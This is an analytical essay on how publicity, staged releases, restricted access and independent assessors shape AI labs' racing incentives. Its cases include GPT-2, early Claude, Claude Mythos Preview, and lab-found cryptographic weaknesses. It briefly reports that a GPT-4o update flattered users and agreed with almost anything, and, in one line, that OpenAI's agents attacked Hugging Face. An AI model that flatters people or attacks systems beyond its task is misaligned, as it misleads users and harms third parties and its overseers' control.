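Publicity can also make a lab more careful, because an unsafe model fails in front of the same audience that a launch attracts. Waiting makes commercial sense for a lab when

fall in the chance of a public failure × cost of that failure > cost of the delay.

Suppose another month of testing would cost a lab $100 million in lost sales and reduce the chance of a public failure from 5% to 2%. Waiting pays only if a failure would cost the lab more than about $3.3 billion. A launch date makes delay more expensive because the lab would have to cancel an event or leave a gap in the program, while fame makes a failure more expensive. 梁 reports that some bank analysts thought OpenAI had made a sensible commercial decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, since a company valued at $1.4 trillion has large customers who could sue or leave after a data breach.

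Public criticism worked quickly in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. Users posted alarming examples, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. It later admitted that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but it had gone ahead because users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a launch. Because the testers had noticed the problem before the launch, a longer test would have helped less than a rule requiring managers to listen to them.

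Investors can be more forgiving than users and regulators. In early January 2026, people were using xAI's Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children without their consent. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. In the week the scandal was spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion.

Publicity also works best against faults that users can see. Flattery and offensive images are obvious, but a model's ability to help with a cyberattack may stay hidden until someone uses it, and even then the attack may be hard to trace to the model. The lab also ignores much of the harm to other people. If a failure would cost the lab $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, the lab in the example above would still launch without the extra month of testing.

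Customers may also reward restraint if they hear about it. In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of Claude. Axios reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days. People still downloaded the app even though Anthropic had loosened its promise to delay dangerous models that same week.

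## Whether holding back a demonstration slows a race

A lab that postpones or cancels a demonstration may hope that its rivals will slow down too, but they can react only to what they learn. What they learn depends on how the lab holds back. It can say nothing, announce a result while keeping the system to itself, or show the system only to people it selects.

Rivals learn the most from a lab's silence when they expect the lab to announce its major results. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that a lab has a major new result, and knows that labs with such results keep quiet about half the time. If several months pass without an announcement, the rival should lower its estimate to 25%, and it may feel less need to hurry. A single rumor can undo that effect, and a rival that expects strong labs to hide everything learns almost nothing from silence.

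When a lab announces a result without giving access to the system, rivals learn that the result is possible and roughly how far behind they are, which gives them a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* presents a model in which this kind of information can make a race more dangerous. But rivals can't test the system or train their own models on its answers, so they lose one way of catching up.

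A private showing should tell rivals very little, as long as the people who see it keep quiet and don't work for a rival. But labs often announce a system publicly and give access to only a few organizations.

### GPT-2 and its copies

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was the first famous attempt to hold back a language model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the release of only a small version "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI also published a paper about GPT-2 and samples of the model's writing, so other researchers knew what they could achieve and broadly how.

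Some researchers considered OpenAI's decision to hold back its larger models a sensible precaution, and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review. The decision did bring OpenAI publicity, and the company gave up little by waiting, because it had no product to sell at the time. But OpenAI also did work that a stunt didn't require. It recruited four research organizations to study the larger models, and asked them about extremist propaganda, bias and ways to detect machine-written text.

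Other groups soon caught up. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported in August 2019 that the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modeling also replicated it that month (*How to Share Dangerous AI*). By then, Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. Larger models were already public when OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* said the company had kept to its plan mainly to provide a test case of a complete staged release.

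Holding back the model therefore gave people about six months before others could build one, and there is little sign that it slowed the field. It did influence other developers. The AI company Hugging Face decided not to release the large version of GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of their own model, GROVER, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. These examples suggest that competitors can copy restraint, although these groups had much less to lose by waiting than frontier labs do now.

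### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not publicize or release it, and used it for safety research instead. In March 2023, the company explained that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and that it tried to be careful even about demonstrating them. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March, reasoning that the gap between its model and what the public could already use had narrowed.

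Anthropic held back Claude in the hope of not starting an AI boom, but the launch of ChatGPT started one anyway. Holding Claude back delayed the boom by at most about six months, the time between Claude's completion and ChatGPT's launch. Even that estimate assumes that a chatbot from a little-known start-up would have caught on, and an impressive system does not always prompt a visible response from rivals, as Meta's Cicero shows.

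Anthropic held back Claude, but OpenAI may have reacted to it anyway. People who spoke to Reuters said Altman hurried ChatGPT out because he had heard about Anthropic's chatbot. A rumor may even put more pressure on a rival than a demonstration does. OpenAI's engineers had to guess how good the unreleased Claude was, whereas they could have tested a public version and found its weaknesses.

Anthropic's delay put it at a large disadvantage. ChatGPT became the product that people associated with AI, and Anthropic did not pass OpenAI in business customers until 2026. A lab considering the same choice today would notice that the race started anyway, with Anthropic behind.

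### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not sell the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a program that instead let defenders use the model to find and repair flaws. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

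Anthropic reasoned that other developers would soon have similar models and some of them might not be careful, so defenders needed a head start. It said at the time that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

Rivals learned a great deal from the announcement. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling. Google, a frontier competitor, was a launch partner and could use the model itself. Anthropic probably had little choice about including Google, because a program to protect the world's browsers and phones would make little sense without the maker of Chrome and Android. This shows how hard it is to give access to the important defenders without also giving it to competitors.

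Critics called Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos marketing, and Altman described it on a podcast as "fear-based marketing". The security company AISLE gave small, cheap models the pieces of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicized, and the models recognized many of them. This suggests that Mythos was less far ahead than the announcement implied. However, AISLE had already picked out the right code, and finding it among millions of lines is a large part of the job. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention, but thought the caution was justified this time.

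The critics were right that Anthropic benefited from the announcement, but the evidence since April suggests that it did not invent the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and was alarmed by what it could do, and in September OpenAI reported that its next model had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking.

OpenAI first responded within a week by offering vetted security workers a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. It must have been preparing this already, so Mythos can have changed the date only slightly. Mythos had a longer-lasting effect on how OpenAI released its models. Parekh (2026), in *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google*, describes how OpenAI gave companies such as Cisco, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks early access to Astra, and withheld its strongest hacking abilities from the general version. Parekh considers this partly a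 "safety pose" for regulators and business customers before the labs sold shares, and partly a response to a real danger.

OpenAI copied Mythos's restricted release, much as smaller groups had copied the staged release of GPT-2, but there is no good evidence that Mythos slowed OpenAI's model development. OpenAI had a comparable model in about five months. Siegler traces the cautious mood of August 2026 to Mythos, but OpenAI cited its own agents' attack on Hugging Face as a reason for pausing that month.

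Anthropic did not hold back for long either. In June it split the technology into two products. By September, according to Parekh, anyone could buy Fable, which had full safeguards, while Mythos, the same model with looser restraints, was for vetted organizations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The public therefore waited about two months for a model of this kind, and after that Anthropic withheld only a set of dangerous abilities.

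Governments reacted more strongly than rivals did, and the announcement evidently got officials' attention even without general access to the model. Within days, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the largest banks to discuss it. In June, intelligence agencies jointly warned of AI-powered attacks, writing that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The agencies named no company, although Anthropic's models dominated the discussion at the time. By August, the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release.

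### Weaknesses in cryptography

Three months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a result in full. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model had found a way to effectively halve the strength of the keys in HAWK, a scheme for signing digital messages designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Working with one researcher, the model found the weakness in 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000.

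A key's strength is measured in doublings of an attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts the work by far more than half. If a key should take 2^128 steps to break, halving its strength leaves 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

Anthropic could safely publish its attack on HAWK because no production system used the scheme. Withholding the attack would have protected nobody and might have allowed a weak scheme to become a standard. Its designers withdrew HAWK the next day. The attack was also a very convincing demonstration because, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), outsiders can easily check a complete attack of this kind by running the code. So every other lab had reliable evidence that a model could do original cryptography research at a price the lab could afford.

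The labs disclosed less when they found weaknesses in cryptography that people actually use. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards for resisting quantum computers.

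The labs had kept their progress toward breaking encryption secret for months. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been discussing it with the government since the summer. The labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, was alarmed, and the government asked the labs to pause the work.

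Accounts differ on whether all three labs paused. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said they had. One of the two said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The labs' joint statement does not mention a pause, but Altman said in an interview that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds.

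Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which is evidence against the idea that one lab can slow a race by keeping quiet. Each lab would have made its discovery even if the other had never looked. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the public HAWK result may have encouraged OpenAI to try something similar. The dates would help settle this, but the labs are withholding them.

The secret also became less useful once the government warned the public. On 2 December the NSA urged organizations to speed up their move to new cryptography immediately and cited private disclosures from AI companies, so foreign labs now know there is something to find. The government could hardly have avoided this, because banks and software companies will not replace their cryptography early unless someone tells them why, and nobody can warn thousands of organizations without rivals hearing about it.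 In response to the warning, Google and Mozilla sped up their plans, and Anthropic and OpenAI now expect to finish replacing their own systems' cryptography in the first half of 2027.

But the warning gave no details, so people guessed at them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumors that AI was close to settling a famous problem in computer science with serious implications for encryption. Anthropic had added to the confusion by publishing a separate, impractical attack on some of the newer methods two days before the NSA's warning. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. Publishing the full details would have been reckless, but even experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was.

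Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that labs should disclose dangerous findings carefully and coordinate with governments and cryptographers, but should not slow the research. The labs' statement also relies on this distinction between controlling disclosure and slowing research. Goldwasser argues that cryptography became strong because experts kept attacking it in the open, and that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on which products people buy.

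The security expert Christopher Soghoian made a similar point to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that lag also applies to cryptography, Anthropic has given up about two-thirds of its lead there.

The case for pausing is that China could steal the work, which VandeHei reports was a fear among intelligence officials, and a pause would leave less to steal. That argument would be strong if defenders needed only a few more weeks, but even the two labs that know most about the problem need until 2027 to replace their own cryptography. A Chinese lab 90 days behind could repeat a September discovery by the end of the year, so a pause in the United States alone wouldn't give defenders enough time. Goldwasser's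 approach would let defenders learn of further weaknesses sooner, though it would leave more findings for a thief to take.

### Showing the evidence to assessors

Labs can also let outsiders examine their unreleased systems and report what they conclude. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, including company equipment, desks and internal tools. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to study this material and share their reasoned conclusions.

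Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasizes that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove sensitive details (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two organizations that study the inner workings of models, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

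METR's first major report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to tell readers that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

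METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the report convinced many readers that AI capable of improving itself would arrive sooner. Rivals can read the report too. The redactions hide how Anthropic achieved its speed, but a rival can judge whether it is falling behind from the speed alone. An assessor's headline finding can therefore spur a race much as a launch can. The effect was probably small this time, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both been saying in public that AI was accelerating their research.

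The assessors also corrected the company's own account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, the company's central estimate was just below 2. The company considered a higher figure plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider who had read only the August report would have had little reason to suspect this.

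Assessors could also check whether competing labs are keeping to an agreed limit, which demonstrations can't do. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could tell each company whether the other was complying, without revealing how either builds its AI models. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that competitors find restraint easier to sustain when they can see each other's progress. The limits on speed that Amodei has proposed would need someone to do this checking. Both companies would have to trust the assessors a great deal, because the same people would know the secrets of two fierce rivals.

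Governments don't necessarily learn more from these arrangements than anyone else. An official who reads METR's report sees the same redactions as a competitor, and Liam Byrne complained about this to the British prime minister. The labs' private talks with the NSA worked better for the government, which learned about the cryptographic weaknesses months before the public and could prepare its warning. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

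Secret regulation may slow a lab without alerting its rivals, but that depends on the motives of the agency in charge. The NSA wants the first look at any significant result in AI-assisted code-breaking, according to Reuters' sources. It has equally good reasons to repair a weakness in American systems and to exploit the same weakness in foreign ones before anyone repairs it. If the findings stay secret, legislators and the public will struggle to tell which it has done. One of the sources said that some cryptographers from other countries could lose access to their own results if the government classified their work.
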